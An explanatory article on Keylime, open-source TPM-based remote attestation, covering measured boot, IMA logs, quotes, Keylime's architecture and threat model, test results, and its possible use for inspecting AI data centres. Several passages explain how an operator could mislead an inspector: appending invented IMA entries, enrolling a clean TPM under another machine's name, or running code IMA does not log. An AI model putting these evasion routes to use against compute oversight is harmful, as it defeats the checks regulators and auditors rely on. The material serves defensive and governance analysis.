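# Keylime: TPM-based remote attestation and its use in AI compute governance

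## How a computer can prove what software it is running

Keylime is open-source software that remotely checks which software a fleet of computers booted and which files they have since run. Researchers at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre, built it for cloud tenants, who had little way to tell whether someone had tampered with their rented servers. *Bootstrapping and Maintaining Trust in the Cloud* (Schear, Cable and colleagues, 2016) described the first version. The Cloud Native Computing Foundation (CNCF), an industry body that hosts open-source projects, accepted Keylime at its Sandbox level in September 2020, according to the CNCF's *Keylime* page. A regulator who wants to know what a data centre full of AI chips is running has much the same problem as those tenants, because somebody else controls the machines.

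Compute governance means overseeing AI development through the chips and data centres that it needs. Training a large model takes many specialised chips, which inspectors can count, unlike ideas or copies of code. But a count does not show what the chips are doing, so people who work on compute governance are interested in tools like Keylime. In their setting, the machines' operator may have reason to mislead the inspecting party, which could be a regulator, an auditor or a foreign state. Keylime's designers instead had in mind a conflict between a machine's rightful user and an intruder.

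Both cases depend on remote attestation, a procedure in which one computer gives another signed evidence of the software it is running. Asking the machine is not enough, because malicious software can change the answer. Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay (2024) call this the "Lying Endpoint" problem in *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules*, a guide for makers of routers and similar equipment. The usual remedy is to keep part of the record of what software has run in a component that the machine's main software cannot rewrite.

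### The chip and its keys

The Trusted Platform Module (TPM) is a security chip that stores running hashes of what a computer has loaded and signs them with keys that never leave the chip. A hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of data. Changing a single bit gives a completely different hash, and for a sound hash function nobody knows how to construct two inputs with the same hash. The rest of the computer can reach the TPM only through a fixed set of commands, which the Trusted Computing Group (TCG), an industry consortium, defines in its *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019).

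The US National Security Agency reports in *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Use Cases* (2024) finding TPM 2.0 chips on desktops, laptops and servers across most enterprise networks. Some TPMs are separate chips on the mainboard, and a person with physical access can eavesdrop by probing the wires that connect them to the rest of the computer. Others are inside the main processor, where eavesdropping is much harder but the certification may be weaker. A virtual TPM (vTPM) is implemented in software, usually for a virtual machine, and may have no link to a physical chip.

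Attestation uses two kinds of key. The endorsement key (EK) identifies a particular TPM, and the manufacturer normally issues a certificate for it. The attestation key (AK) signs the evidence. (Schear and colleagues call it the AIK, after the older version of the standard.) The TPM does not sign evidence with the EK, which is used only for encryption and decryption while a new AK is being set up. This is partly for privacy, since a single permanent signing key would let outsiders link everything a machine does.

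An intruder with full control of the operating system can still send commands to the TPM, so the AK can sign only hashes that the TPM itself has computed. Every statement the TPM generates about its own state begins with a fixed marker. If someone submits outside data for signing, the TPM checks whether it starts with that marker. If it does, the TPM withholds the ticket required for signing with the AK. The intruder can therefore get signatures on genuine evidence or harmless data, but not on a forged statement about the machine.

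Anyone with access to a TPM can create new keys on it, but a key pair made in ordinary software looks the same from outside. The checker therefore needs proof that an attestation key (AK) is held in a genuine TPM. To get this proof, the checker encrypts a secret to the TPM's endorsement key (EK) and ties the secret to the AK's identity. Only a TPM that holds both keys can recover the secret and send it back.

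None of this identifies the computer that contains the chip. The Trusted Computing Group deliberately left information about the host machine out of the EK certificate, according to *Attestation Security*, a chapter of Keylime's documentation. A separate certificate from the computer's manufacturer, with a serial number, can link the chip to the computer. Even then, Fedorkow and colleagues warn that if a thief moves a TPM with an authentic identity into a counterfeit device, a verifier may be unable to tell that device from a real one. They ask the device's owner to provide physical protection, which is reasonable advice for a company guarding its own routers but less helpful to an inspector who doubts the owner.

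### Registers and the extend rule

The running hashes live in platform configuration registers (PCRs), of which a typical TPM has 24 for each hash function that it supports. Software cannot write a chosen value into a PCR. It can only extend the register, which means that the TPM joins the new measurement to the old value, hashes the two together and stores the result:

new value = hash(old value, measurement)

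A reboot resets the PCRs. The standard also allows some PCRs to be reset without a reboot, but not those that hold the boot record and the file record described below.

A toy version of the rule, which is insecure, shows why the rule is useful. It computes new = (31 × old + measurement) mod 1000, starting from 0, where "mod 1000" means keeping the last three digits. Suppose a machine loads three programs with measurements 12, 45 and 78, and someone later changes the 45 in the log to 46.

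| Step | Genuine log | Register | Edited log | Recomputed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 45 | 417 | 46 | 418 |
| 3 | 78 | 5 | 78 | 36 |

The TPM holds 5, but a verifier that recomputes the value from the edited log gets 36, so the log does not match. The order of the measurements also matters, since taking the same three as 45, 12, 78 gives 695. One short number therefore represents the whole history, however long the log grows.

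The toy is insecure because a forger can work backwards. After changing 45 to 46, the forger can change 78 to 47 to bring the final value back to 5. With a real hash function such as SHA-256, nobody knows how to find the compensating entry. The older TPM 1.2 used only SHA-1, for which researchers have produced collisions (two inputs with the same hash), so Fedorkow and colleagues recommend TPM 2.0.

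### From firmware to files

Measured boot applies the extend rule to start-up by having each component hash the next one into the TPM before running it. The firmware, the first code to run at power-on, measures the bootloader, adds an entry to the boot log and then hands over control. The bootloader does the same for the kernel, the core of the operating system. Because each component is measured before it runs, a doctored kernel's hash is already in the register when the kernel starts, and the kernel has no command for removing it.

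Different kinds of measurement go to different registers, so that an update to one component does not disturb the values for the rest. Fedorkow and colleagues give the usual allocation:

| PCR | What it records |
|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | Initial firmware and its configuration |
| 2 and 3 | Drivers for add-in devices and their configuration |
| 4 and 5 | Bootloader and its configuration |
| 6 | Measurements specific to the vendor |
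| 7 | Secure Boot keys and policy |
| 8 and 9 | Measurements that the bootloader makes |
| 10 | Measurements that the operating system makes, such as file hashes |

On Linux, PCR 10 is used by the Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), the part of the kernel that hashes files as programs use them and records the hashes in a log tied to the TPM. The first entry is a hash of PCRs 0 to 9, which ties the log to the preceding boot. After that, according to the IMA documentation's *IMA and EVM Concepts*, the kernel checks each file access against a policy. If a rule applies, it hashes the file's contents, adds the hash to the log and extends PCR 10. IMA does not log files that no rule covers. By default, it also does not measure the same contents twice, so the log can show that a program ran at least once since boot, but not how often or for how long.

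The verifier checks the boot registers and PCR 10 differently. Start-up follows a fixed sequence, so a vendor can publish the value that a given firmware version should produce. A running server opens thousands of files in an unpredictable order, so PCR 10 has no single correct value. The verifier instead needs the complete log, which it replays to confirm the register's value before checking each entry against a list of acceptable hashes. The NSA found in 2024 that few vendors publish such a list.

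Measured boot records a hash of each start-up component but does not block any code from running. The NSA describes the TPM as "an observer by design", so another party must read the record and act on it. Secure Boot, which people often confuse with measured boot, is a firmware feature that checks each start-up component for an approved signature and refuses to run code without one. It gives an outside party nothing to check. It also has a known weakness: an attacker can install an old bootloader with a security hole, and the firmware will accept it because the vendor's signature is still valid. Vendors are slow to revoke such signatures because revocation can stop many uncompromised machines from booting. Measured boot makes the substitution detectable because the old bootloader has a different hash from the current one. Keylime's developers therefore advise users to check the hashes themselves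 and not to rely on Secure Boot.

### Quotes and fresh random numbers

A log and a register on the far side of a network are worth little until the TPM signs something. A quote is a statement signed by the TPM that gives PCR values together with a fresh random number from the party asking. (To save space, TPM 2.0 signs one hash of the selected PCRs, and the verifier collects the values separately and recomputes it.)

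In the toy example, the verifier might send the number 8841. The TPM signs "register 5, number 8841" with its AK, and the machine returns this with the log 12, 45, 78. The verifier checks the signature, checks that 8841 is the number it just sent, replays the log to confirm that it produces 5, and only then checks whether programs 12, 45 and 78 are approved. An intruder who takes over the machine might have a copy of yesterday's clean quote. That quote has a valid signature, but it contains yesterday's number, say 2207, and the intruder cannot change the number without invalidating the signature.

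Even if the request includes a fresh number, a compromised machine can pass it to a clean one and return the clean machine's answer. To detect this, the verifier has to know which attestation key (AK) belongs to which machine, as well as check the signature.

### Measuring and certifying

Keylime's developers separate the component that measures software from the component that certifies the measurements. The firmware and bootloader take measurements during boot, and IMA takes them once Linux is running. The TPM only certifies them. It hashes whatever it receives without checking the source, and it cannot compare a measurement with the program it is supposed to describe. In the toy example, if a malicious bootloader starts program 46 but sends 45 to the TPM, the register still ends at 5, the log replays to 5 and the signature is valid, even though the log records the wrong program.

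Trusting a log therefore requires trusting the code that wrote it. A verifier can trust the IMA log if the boot log shows a known kernel, and can trust that entry if the bootloader and firmware are also known. The chain ends at the first code to run, because no earlier code has measured it. TCG's standard calls such elements roots of trust, which "must be trusted because misbehavior is not detectable". Manufacturers can make this code hard to replace, but the TPM cannot prove that it is trustworthy.

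Because the TPM accepts measurements from any program, a program with sufficient privileges can add invented entries to the end of the IMA log, and the verifier cannot distinguish them from real ones. This does little for an intruder, since adding entries does not remove the one already recorded for the intruder's own program. But an AI operator under inspection might want to show that an approved program ran when it did not, and an invented entry would serve that purpose. If the kernel has not been compromised, an IMA log is therefore decent evidence that no unlisted program started from a file covered by the policy, but poor evidence that any particular program ran.

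### What a quote does not show

A quote covers what the machine loaded up to the moment of signing, but not the current contents of memory. IMA hashes a file when a program first opens it, and its documentation lists later changes to memory among the attacks it will not detect. An attacker who exploits a bug in an approved web server and runs code inside that process may never open a new file for IMA to hash. Schear and colleagues acknowledged this limit in 2016 and pointed to separate research systems that inspect a running kernel. Keylime still does not inspect memory at run time, according to *TPM-Attest* (2026), a paper on detecting cheats in Linux games.

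A quote also does not show what a permitted program is computing. The hash of a Python interpreter is the same whether the interpreter is adding up invoices or training a neural network. IMA can hash the scripts and data files that a program reads, if its policy covers them, but it cannot hash data that goes straight from the network into memory, because there is no file. Two machines could therefore return the same list of hashes after training very different models, if they ran identical software on different data from a remote server.

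## How Keylime checks a fleet of machines

A quote covers one machine at one moment, so Keylime repeats the exchange every few seconds across a whole fleet. It compares the results with the administrator's policies and raises an alarm when a machine fails a check. The design shows what Keylime should guarantee if its assumptions hold, but by default Keylime does not check several of those assumptions, such as the one about which physical computer a TPM sits in.

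### The four components

The agent is a program that runs on each machine being checked, requests quotes from its TPM, and collects the logs. The registrar stores the public keys of the fleet's TPMs. The verifier checks the quotes and logs. The tenant is a command-line tool that an administrator uses to add machines and set policies. It is named after the cloud customers who did this job in the 2016 design.

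The agent runs on a machine that an intruder may control. Keylime's checks do not depend on trusting it, because it only carries messages between the TPM and the other components. A compromised agent can withhold evidence or send invalid data, but it cannot forge a quote or alter a log without detection.

The registrar, verifier and tenant must be trustworthy, so it matters where they run. Schear and colleagues considered several places for the verifier, including the customer's premises and a rented cloud server. They also built a verifier on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, which a customer could place in the provider's data centre as a small trusted appliance.

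### Enrolling a machine

Suppose an administrator adds a server called node-17. When the agent on the server starts, it creates a new AK in the TPM. It then sends the registrar an identifier for the machine, the public halves of the EK and the AK, and the manufacturer's certificate for the EK.

So far the registrar has only the agent's claim that the two keys belong to the same TPM. To test this, the registrar sends a secret that only a TPM holding both keys can decrypt. The agent has the TPM decrypt the secret, then uses the secret to compute a keyed hash of the machine's identifier. The registrar computes the same hash, and if the hashes match, it marks the AK as valid.

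This proves that both keys are in the same TPM. A software imitation could also answer correctly with its own EK, so Keylime relies on the manufacturer's certificate to show that the TPM is genuine. The registrar checked this certificate in the 2016 design, but in the current software the tenant checks it against a store of manufacturers' certificates. The tenant then gives the verifier node-17's AK and the policies for that machine, and the verifier can begin its checks.

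### One round of checks

The verifier sends the agent a fresh random number and a list of PCRs to report. The agent returns a quote, the PCR values, the boot log and the IMA log. After validating the quote and the replayed logs, the verifier compares the log entries with its policies.

The boot policy applies to individual log entries because whole PCR values vary too much between machines. A large fleet may have hundreds of legitimate combinations of hardware and firmware. According to Keylime's *Use Measured Boot*, a machine that boots over the network records the address of its network card in PCR 1, so no other machine has the same value. A policy can test, for example, that Secure Boot was on and that the kernel started with acceptable options. Keylime includes a script that drafts the reference data from the boot log of a known machine.

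An administrator has to set this up, however. Under the default boot policy, "accept-all", the verifier does not check the log's contents. At most, it confirms that the log matches the PCRs, so a machine with an unknown kernel can pass this part of the check. This leaves a gap in the chain, because the IMA log can be trusted only if the kernel that wrote it is known. An administrator can partly close the gap by listing in the runtime policy the expected value of the IMA log's first entry, which is the hash of PCRs 0 to 9. But that value changes with every update to the firmware, bootloader or kernel.

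The runtime policy lists the paths of permitted files with their acceptable hashes, along with patterns for paths that the verifier should ignore. Keylime's *Runtime Integrity Monitoring* suggests testing this by running an unlisted script that prints a greeting, with full privileges, on a monitored machine. In the sample output, the verifier finds 781 acceptable entries and one unlisted file, and it fails the machine. It does so even though the script is harmless, because it only checks files against the policy and does not try to detect malicious ones.

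Keeping such a list current takes work, so Keylime can also accept any file signed with an approved key. However, an intruder can rename a signed file, or restore an old version with a security hole, and the signature will still be valid.

The result also depends on what IMA logs. Keylime's demonstration rules for IMA cover programs, shared libraries and kernel modules, but they skip temporary in-memory file systems and the overlay file systems used by containers, which bundle a program with the files it needs. If someone copied these rules unchanged, IMA would not log a program that an intruder started from one of these file systems, so the verifier could not fail the machine for running it.

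When node-17 fails, the verifier marks it as failed, stops polling it and sends a revocation message. Agents on other machines can listen for the message and change their local rules to block node-17. Schear and colleagues also connected Keylime to a certificate authority, which could cancel the failed machine's certificate, and to a program for managing secrets, which replaced any keys the machine had held. These steps isolate the machine and alert someone, but they don't stop the unlisted program, which has already started by the time the verifier detects it.

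### Delivering secrets with a split key

A new cloud server often needs passwords or keys before it can do useful work. In 2016 customers commonly sent these unencrypted through the cloud provider, where a dishonest employee could read them. Schear and colleagues wanted to release such secrets only to a machine that the customer had requested and that had passed its checks.

Their solution was to encrypt the secrets with a fresh key K and split K into two shares. The tenant chooses a random number V of the same length as K and computes

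U = K XOR V

XOR compares two numbers bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ and 0 where they match. With K = 1011 and V = 0110, U is 1101. The machine recovers the key by XORing the two shares, since 1101 XOR 0110 = 1011.

Neither share reveals anything about K on its own. If someone intercepts U = 1101, V could still be any of 16 values, each giving a different K, and all 16 are equally likely because the tenant picked V at random. V alone doesn't help either, because the tenant chose it without regard to K. The real keys have 256 bits, but the same argument applies.

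Delivery then goes as follows:

1. The tenant gives V to the verifier, together with the policy for the new machine. The encrypted secrets travel through the cloud provider, who cannot read them.
2. The machine creates a temporary key pair for receiving the shares. A hash of the public key goes into each quote beside the random number, so an eavesdropper cannot substitute another key.
3. The tenant requests a quote that only confirms the identity of the TPM, and sends U encrypted to the temporary key.
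4. The verifier requests a full quote, checks the machine's state against the policy and sends V only if the machine passes.
5. The machine combines U and V into K and decrypts the secrets.

If a corrupt verifier released V to a machine that should not have it, V would be useless unless the tenant had also sent that machine U. The tenant can send U without checking the machine's software, because the verifier will not send V to a machine in a bad state. After a reboot, the machine still has U in the TPM's permanent storage, but it must pass the verifier's checks again to get V.

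The later software still uses this scheme, with keys named "u_key" and "v_key", according to Keylime's *Secure Payloads*. The scheme protects secrets until they are delivered. An intruder who breaks in afterwards may find them decrypted in memory, and the administrator then has to rely on revocation.

### Pull and push

In the pull model, Keylime's original design, the verifier connects to each agent and requests evidence. Each machine must therefore accept incoming connections, which many firewalls block. In the push model, the agent contacts the verifier instead, so the machine needs no open port.

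Keylime's *Push-Model Attestation* divides each push cycle into two phases. In the first, the agent lists the kinds of evidence and the cryptographic methods it supports. The verifier chooses among them and replies with a random number, the PCRs to include in the quote and a deadline. In the second phase, the agent obtains the quote, collects the logs and submits them together. The verifier acknowledges receipt at once, checks the evidence in the background and records a pass or a failure. The agent decides when to start a cycle, but it cannot prepare a quote in advance because the random number arrives only at the end of the first phase.

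| | Pull | Push |
|---|---|---|
| Who opens the connection | Verifier | Agent |
| Open port on the checked machine | Required | Not required |
| Default interval | 2 seconds | 60 seconds |
| How the verifier notices a silent machine | Its requests go unanswered | A timer runs out |
| Status in the documentation | Stable | Experimental |

A machine that stops reporting in push mode cannot submit evidence again until it re-registers or an administrator readmits it. The timeout needs to be set with care because its default is 10 seconds (five times the verifier's two-second interval), while the agent reports once a minute by default. According to Keylime's troubleshooting advice, the agent's interval should be shorter than the timeout. A single verifier cannot run both modes, so a mixed fleet needs at least two.

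The manual for release 7.14.2, which came out in June (Keylime, 2026), still marks push as experimental. The Linux vendor Red Hat nevertheless includes an agent with push support in version 10.2 of its enterprise system.

### Keeping the evidence

The verifier normally discards the evidence after checking it. This works for an administrator who wants to know about an intrusion now, but an auditor who arrives six months later would have to trust the verifier's result. Durable attestation keeps the evidence so that someone else can repeat the check.

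According to Red Hat's *Keylime's durable attestation makes security auditable* (2023), the archive must include the quotes and logs, the policies in force at the time, and the registrar's records of which AK belonged to which EK. The signatures on the policies and the registrar's records also go into a transparency log, a public or shared ledger that makes later changes detectable. Without this log, the people who wrote a policy could alter it afterwards to make an old failure look like a pass.

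To recheck a past result, the auditor first confirms the policy and the registrar's record against the ledger. The auditor then checks the quote's signature with the AK and replays the logs against the quote, as the verifier did originally. After that, the auditor can apply either the old policy, which should give the same verdict, or a new policy. For instance, if researchers have since found a vulnerability in a program, the archive shows which machines ran it and when each first did.

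Whoever stores the quotes cannot alter them without breaking the signatures. Every quote also includes a random number and a reading from the TPM's clock, so replacing a quote that shows a problem with a copy of an earlier one would repeat the random number and put the clock readings out of sequence. Red Hat's engineers therefore argue that the verifier no longer needs to be trusted. This holds for the content of the records that survive, but deleting a record is easier than forging one, and an auditor will notice the gap only by knowing how often the machine should have reported. The TPM's clock is also more reliable for the order of events than for the time of day.

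The registrar remains a weak point. If an intruder makes it record a false link between an EK and an AK, every later quote signed with that AK appears to come from the wrong TPM. The ledger helps the auditor find the affected records but cannot repair them. Durable attestation was experimental in 2023. Keylime's verifier manual now lists settings for an archive, a transparency log and an outside time-stamping service.

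### What the attacker may and may not do

Keylime's developers consider an attack successful if it makes the verifier report the wrong result. This includes making a healthy machine fail, because other systems may act on the result and a false failure could spread through a network.

Keylime's threat model assumes an attacker who can read, block and change every message on the network, including messages between the agent and the TPM, but cannot break the cryptography. The attacker also controls the checked machine's files and memory, except for the attesting environment, which produces the evidence. This environment consists of the firmware, bootloader and kernel that take the measurements, and the TPM that certifies them. The attacker cannot take over or impersonate the verifier, registrar, tenant or any part of the attesting environment.

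The developers exclude attacks that exploit a poor policy, a misconfiguration or anything the logs do not record. They also exclude changes to a root of trust, such as the TPM or the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer that loads the firmware on many servers.

The boundary around the kernel is the hardest to defend in practice. The threat model gives an attacker control of memory but assumes the running kernel, which is also in memory, is out of reach. An intruder who starts an unlisted program is within the model, and Keylime should catch the program if the policies are sound. But if the intruder uses a bug to take over the running kernel, they control the code that writes later entries in the IMA log, and the guarantee no longer holds.

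The assumption about the server side has also sometimes failed. LinuxSecurity (2026) carried an advisory, rated critical, about a flaw that let outsiders perform administrative operations without proper authentication. Keylime's developers fixed it. They also fixed an earlier flaw in how the registrar handled duplicate machine identifiers, which openSUSE (2025) lists among its December updates. Bugs like these are normal in network software, but an attacker who can send commands to the verifier does not need to defeat the TPM.

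The 2016 paper described a somewhat different attacker. Schear and colleagues called the cloud provider "semitrusted", meaning that the organisation was honest but a rogue employee might control some of its racks. They assumed this employee would not physically tamper with the processor, memory or TPM. Neither version of the threat model covers an operator who owns all the machines and wants to mislead the verifier.

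### Which machine is it?

An EK certificate does not identify the computer that contains the TPM, and by default Keylime does not either. The agent generates a random identifier or uses one that the administrator supplies, and the registrar, verifier and tenant do not check that the identifier belongs to the machine the agent runs on.

During enrolment, an intruder on node-17 could register a clean machine's TPM under node-17's name. The verifier would then receive valid quotes from a genuine TPM, but they would describe the wrong computer. An administrator can prevent this by reading the EK directly from each server on delivery and keeping an inventory of which EK belongs to which server. Red Hat's engineers suggest including each server's model, memory and position in the data centre in the same inventory.

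Manufacturers can do part of this work with an initial device identity, or IDevID. While building the server, the manufacturer has the TPM generate an identity key and a matching attestation key, and certifies both. As Keylime's *IDevID and IAK* explains, Keylime can tie the AK to this identity during registration, so that node-17 has to prove that its TPM belongs to the server with the expected serial number. Unless the administrator makes this check compulsory, the registrar also accepts machines that present only an EK. The check requires hardware that comes with the certificates. NVIDIA, for example, installs an initial attestation key in the TPMs of some of its network switches.

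A factory certificate records which TPM the manufacturer put into which computer, but it does not show whether the TPM is still there or where the computer is now. Somebody has to check both by looking at the machine, or trust people who are able to look at it.

### When the TPM is software

Virtual machines in a public cloud usually have a virtual TPM (vTPM), which the provider runs as part of the hypervisor, the software that hosts them. Keylime's developers tell users never to rely on a TPM emulator in production, because it has no hardware behind it. A cloud vTPM is also software, but the provider is supposed to protect it from the customer's virtual machine and from other customers.

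Schear and colleagues checked this protection with what they called a deep quote. The vTPM produced an ordinary quote, and the physical TPM in the host signed a second one containing a hash of the first. The provider published a signed list of approved hypervisor measurements, and the customer compared the second quote with that list. Most large providers used closed-source hypervisors, so customers could not tell what an approved version did. Schear and colleagues still saw some value in the check, because it committed the provider to the same version on many hosts. If a government forced the provider to install a special hypervisor on one customer's host to spy on that customer, the measurement would reveal the change.

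Deep quotes worked only with the older TPM 1.2, and Keylime's developers never extended them to TPM 2.0. Most vTPMs today have no link to a physical chip, and no certification programme exists for them, so a customer must normally trust the provider's claim that the vTPM follows the standard. Google Cloud lets customers look up the EK of each virtual machine's vTPM, which prevents an intruder from substituting a different one, but the check still relies on Google to report the correct EK.

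Running the vTPM inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a region of memory that the processor protects from the rest of the machine, could provide a better basis for trust because the processor could attest to the vTPM's code. The verifier would also have to tie each quote to one running copy, since a dishonest hypervisor could clone a virtual machine together with its vTPM and mix up the copies' answers. Keylime has no specific support for TEEs yet, and its developers warn that many cloud versions of TEEs still require trust in the provider's software. On Microsoft's Azure, for example, the vTPM's security depends on a feature of the hypervisor.

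## What tests and deployments have shown

Keylime needs fast checks to monitor machines frequently, and its alarms are useful only if most of them are real. Researchers have measured the speed of its checks several times since 2016. Much less is public about its alarms, but the evidence suggests that ordinary software updates can cause operators more trouble than slow TPM chips do.

### The 2016 experiments

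Schear and colleagues tested the first version of Keylime on a private cluster, a single server and a Raspberry Pi. The cluster ran OpenStack, an open-source system for building clouds, and hosted virtual machines of two sizes. The server had a six-core processor, a physical TPM and Xen, a hypervisor that can give each virtual machine a vTPM. The Raspberry Pi, with one gigabyte of memory, stood in for the cheap verifier that a customer could leave in the provider's data centre. Each experiment ran for one or two minutes. On average, the TPM operations took this long:

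| Operation | Physical TPM | vTPM | Deep quote (both TPMs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making a quote | 725 ms | 68.5 ms | 1,395 ms |
| Checking a quote | 4.64 ms | 4.64 ms | 5.33 ms |

The physical TPM took 725 ms to make a quote, about 150 times as long as the verifier took to check it. A machine with that TPM can therefore supply at most 1.4 quotes per second, however fast its main processor is. A vTPM is quicker because it runs on the main processor.

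Schear and colleagues wanted the verifier to react to a violation within a second. It took 110 ms for a virtual machine with a vTPM and 781 ms for a server with a physical TPM. Both figures are best cases, in which the verifier requests a quote just after the violation. With the current default intervals of two seconds (pull) and a minute (push), detection time usually depends more on the wait between checks than on the speed of the chip.

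Schear and colleagues tested how many machines one verifier could handle by running it against about 500 test machines with emulated TPMs. Each machine immediately returned a quote prepared in advance, so the verifier never had to wait for a chip. A verifier on a physical server checked up to about 2,500 quotes per second. They concluded that a well-equipped verifier could watch thousands of machines and detect violations within five to ten seconds. A small virtual machine or a Raspberry Pi could do the same for hundreds.

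In practice a verifier also has to wait for the network. Schear and colleagues studied this by adding delay between the cloud and a verifier on the customer's premises. The verifier used 50 worker processes to check 250 machines. The last column of the table below gives the time each worker spent on a quote, calculated by dividing the 50 workers by the measured rate.

| Round-trip network delay | Quotes checked per second | Time per quote for each worker |
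|---|---|---|
| 4 ms | 937 | 53 ms |
| 25 ms | 613 | 82 ms |
| 50 ms | 398 | 126 ms |
| 75 ms | 282 | 177 ms |
| 100 ms | 208 | 240 ms |
| 150 ms | 141 | 355 ms |

Each extra millisecond of delay adds roughly two milliseconds to a worker's time, perhaps because the worker needs one round trip to open a connection and another to fetch the quote. Schear and colleagues recommended running the verifier in the cloud, close to the machines it checks.

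A worker has to wait for a slow TPM just as it does for a slow network. If every quote took the 781 ms measured with a physical TPM, the 50 workers would check only about 64 quotes per second. That is still enough to check 250 servers every four seconds, and adding workers would raise the rate, since a waiting process uses hardly any processor time. But the headline figure of 2,500 per second is a poor guide to how fast a verifier can work when it has to wait for physical TPMs.

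The delay test also involved little or no checking of logs, so it mostly measured how fast the verifier could fetch quotes and check signatures. The bandwidth that Schear and colleagues report comes to about 400 bytes per quote. An IMA log with 781 entries, like the one in Keylime's own example, would need about 25,000 bytes for the SHA-256 hashes alone.

These results are now mainly of historical interest, because Schear and colleagues wrote the whole system in Python and used the older TPM 1.2. The current agent is written in Rust, a faster language, according to *Trusting the Cloud-Native Edge* (2024). More recently, *TPM-Attest* reported that Keylime took about 12 seconds to attest a machine for the first time and under 3 seconds each time after that. Its comparison gives only totals, so it doesn't show how much of that time the TPM accounts for.

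### Renting whole servers

Cloud customers who rent a whole physical server don't have to trust a hypervisor, but the previous customer may have tampered with the server's firmware. *Supporting Security Sensitive Tenants in a Bare-Metal Cloud* (2019) describes Bolted, a system that uses Keylime to detect this. Bolted first places a server on an isolated network. It then moves the server to the customer's network if the firmware passes Keylime's checks, or to a pool of rejected machines if it fails. Some of Keylime's creators also worked on Bolted, so this was not an independent test.

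On a server with LinuxBoot, an open-source replacement for most of the usual firmware, set-up took under three minutes without attestation and under four with it, an increase of around 25%. With standard firmware, attestation, and encryption of both disk and network traffic, Bolted took about seven minutes. Foreman, a popular set-up tool with none of these protections, took 1.6 times as long. Much of Bolted's advantage came from loading the operating system over the network, whereas Foreman had to copy all of it to the local disk and then restart the server.

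Set-up times stayed fairly flat when up to eight servers started at once, but rose substantially with 16. One cause was the small storage system, which slowed the servers down even without attestation. With attestation, the servers also had to take turns because the prototype had only one airlock, which the developers intended to fix. Their cluster had only 16 servers, so the experiment could not show how the system would behave with thousands.

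Bolted's developers also measured how much IMA slows down a working server. They compiled the Linux kernel, which involves opening many files and starting many programs. Their IMA policy covered every program that ran and every file that the administrator account read, so they ran the job from that account to make IMA measure all of it. IMA caused no noticeable slowdown. The developers considered this an unrealistically heavy test, so IMA should affect a typical server even less. However, the cluster's servers had no TPMs, so the developers used a software TPM and imitated the delays they had measured on another server with a real chip.

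They then ran an unlisted script to simulate an intrusion. Keylime can detect such a violation in under a second, and cutting the affected server off from the others' encrypted connections took about three seconds in all. That is fast for an automatic response, but an intruder who already knows what to steal could do some damage in that time.

Encryption added far more overhead than attestation. Customers who do not trust the provider's network have to encrypt the traffic between their servers. This slowed scientific programs by about 18% to 200%, depending on how much data the servers exchanged. Encrypting both the traffic and the disks made sorting a 260-gigabyte data set take about 30% longer. Bolted could not check firmware that the main processor cannot reach, including the firmware on some graphics processors and network cards.

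### Confidential virtual machines and edge devices

Customers who rent virtual machines usually have to trust the provider's vTPM. Narayanan, Carvalho and colleagues tried to remove the need for that trust in *Remote attestation of SEV-SNP confidential VMs using e-vTPMs* (2023). SEV-SNP, a feature of AMD server processors, encrypts a virtual machine's memory and prevents the hypervisor from changing it. The researchers ran a vTPM under this protection, out of the provider's reach, and had Keylime attest the virtual machine through it.

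Keylime needed little modification. A vTPM created together with a virtual machine has no manufacturer to certify it, so Keylime needed another way to establish that the vTPM was genuine, but the rest of the registration and attestation protocols worked unchanged. This is good evidence that Keylime's design is compatible with TEEs, although it comes from a research prototype. The customer still has to trust AMD.

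*Trusting the Cloud-Native Edge* describes a 2024 prototype that uses Keylime to attest small computers outside the data centre as Kubernetes workers. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running containers on many machines, can send work to such devices in places like shops and factories, where strangers may be able to touch them. In the prototype, each device has its own identity in the cluster, with permissions that can change over time.

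The same paper discusses an earlier prototype that used Keylime on a Raspberry Pi. The Raspberry Pi has no built-in trusted code to take the first measurement at start-up, and a TPM cannot supply that code, so the prototype's developers had to propose substitutes.

### False alarms after updates

The 2016 experiments were too short for routine software updates to affect them. But a working fleet receives updates all the time, and each update replaces files whose hashes are in the runtime policy.

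If 500 servers install a new version of a shared library overnight, all of them may fail attestation by morning without any attack. The next time a program on a server loads the library, IMA logs a hash that is not in the policy, and the verifier fails that server. The verifier cannot distinguish the update from tampering, because both produce an unknown hash for a known file. If the administrator has connected revocation to other systems, those systems may also cut off the 500 healthy servers.

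Ruffin, Wang and colleagues showed in experiments that unexpected operating-system updates can make attestation fail (*Towards Continuous Integrity Attestation and Its Challenges in Practice*, 2025), according to a summary in *PRA-TLS* (Sasaki, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026), a paper on attesting programs that use TEEs. Automatically generating policies as the software changed reduced the problem, but the summary gives no false-alarm rate with or without these policies. Ruffin and colleagues also found gaps in what Keylime and IMA detect.

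Gheorghe Almasi of IBM Research, who co-wrote this paper, also worked on the SEV-SNP study and spoke for IBM when it announced its use of Keylime. This makes the finding about false alarms more convincing, because someone who had promoted the software had little reason to exaggerate its problems. It also means that a fairly small group has produced much of the published evidence on Keylime, both favourable and unfavourable.

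Automatic policies work only if the new hashes reach the verifier before the machines start using the new files. An administrator can arrange this by letting machines install updates only from a local copy of the vendor's software repository. When an update arrives there, a program hashes the new files and adds the hashes to the policy before the machines receive the update.

During an update, the policy has to accept both the old and the new version, because the machines do not all update at once. Afterwards someone has to remove the old hashes, or an intruder could restore the old version unnoticed. The administrator also has to protect the program that writes the policy, since anyone who controls it can approve any file.

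Keylime's developers have largely left users to build and maintain the list of permitted files. An older version of Keylime's manual, *Run-time Integrity Monitoring*, includes a script that drafts the list, but it calls the script "only a guide" and encourages users to "be creative" in working out their own process for maintaining the list. This may be easy for a company with a few standard server images, but it is harder when many teams install their own software.

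### Who uses Keylime

In July 2021, IBM announced that it was using Keylime in its public cloud. Peters and Almasi (2021), of Red Hat and IBM, wrote in a CNCF guest post that Keylime checked the firmware and operating-system components that start IBM's servers. A server had to pass before it could run any customer's work. The checks continued afterwards, and IBM stopped offering customers any server that failed. IBM ran these checks partly to meet security requirements such as FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services.

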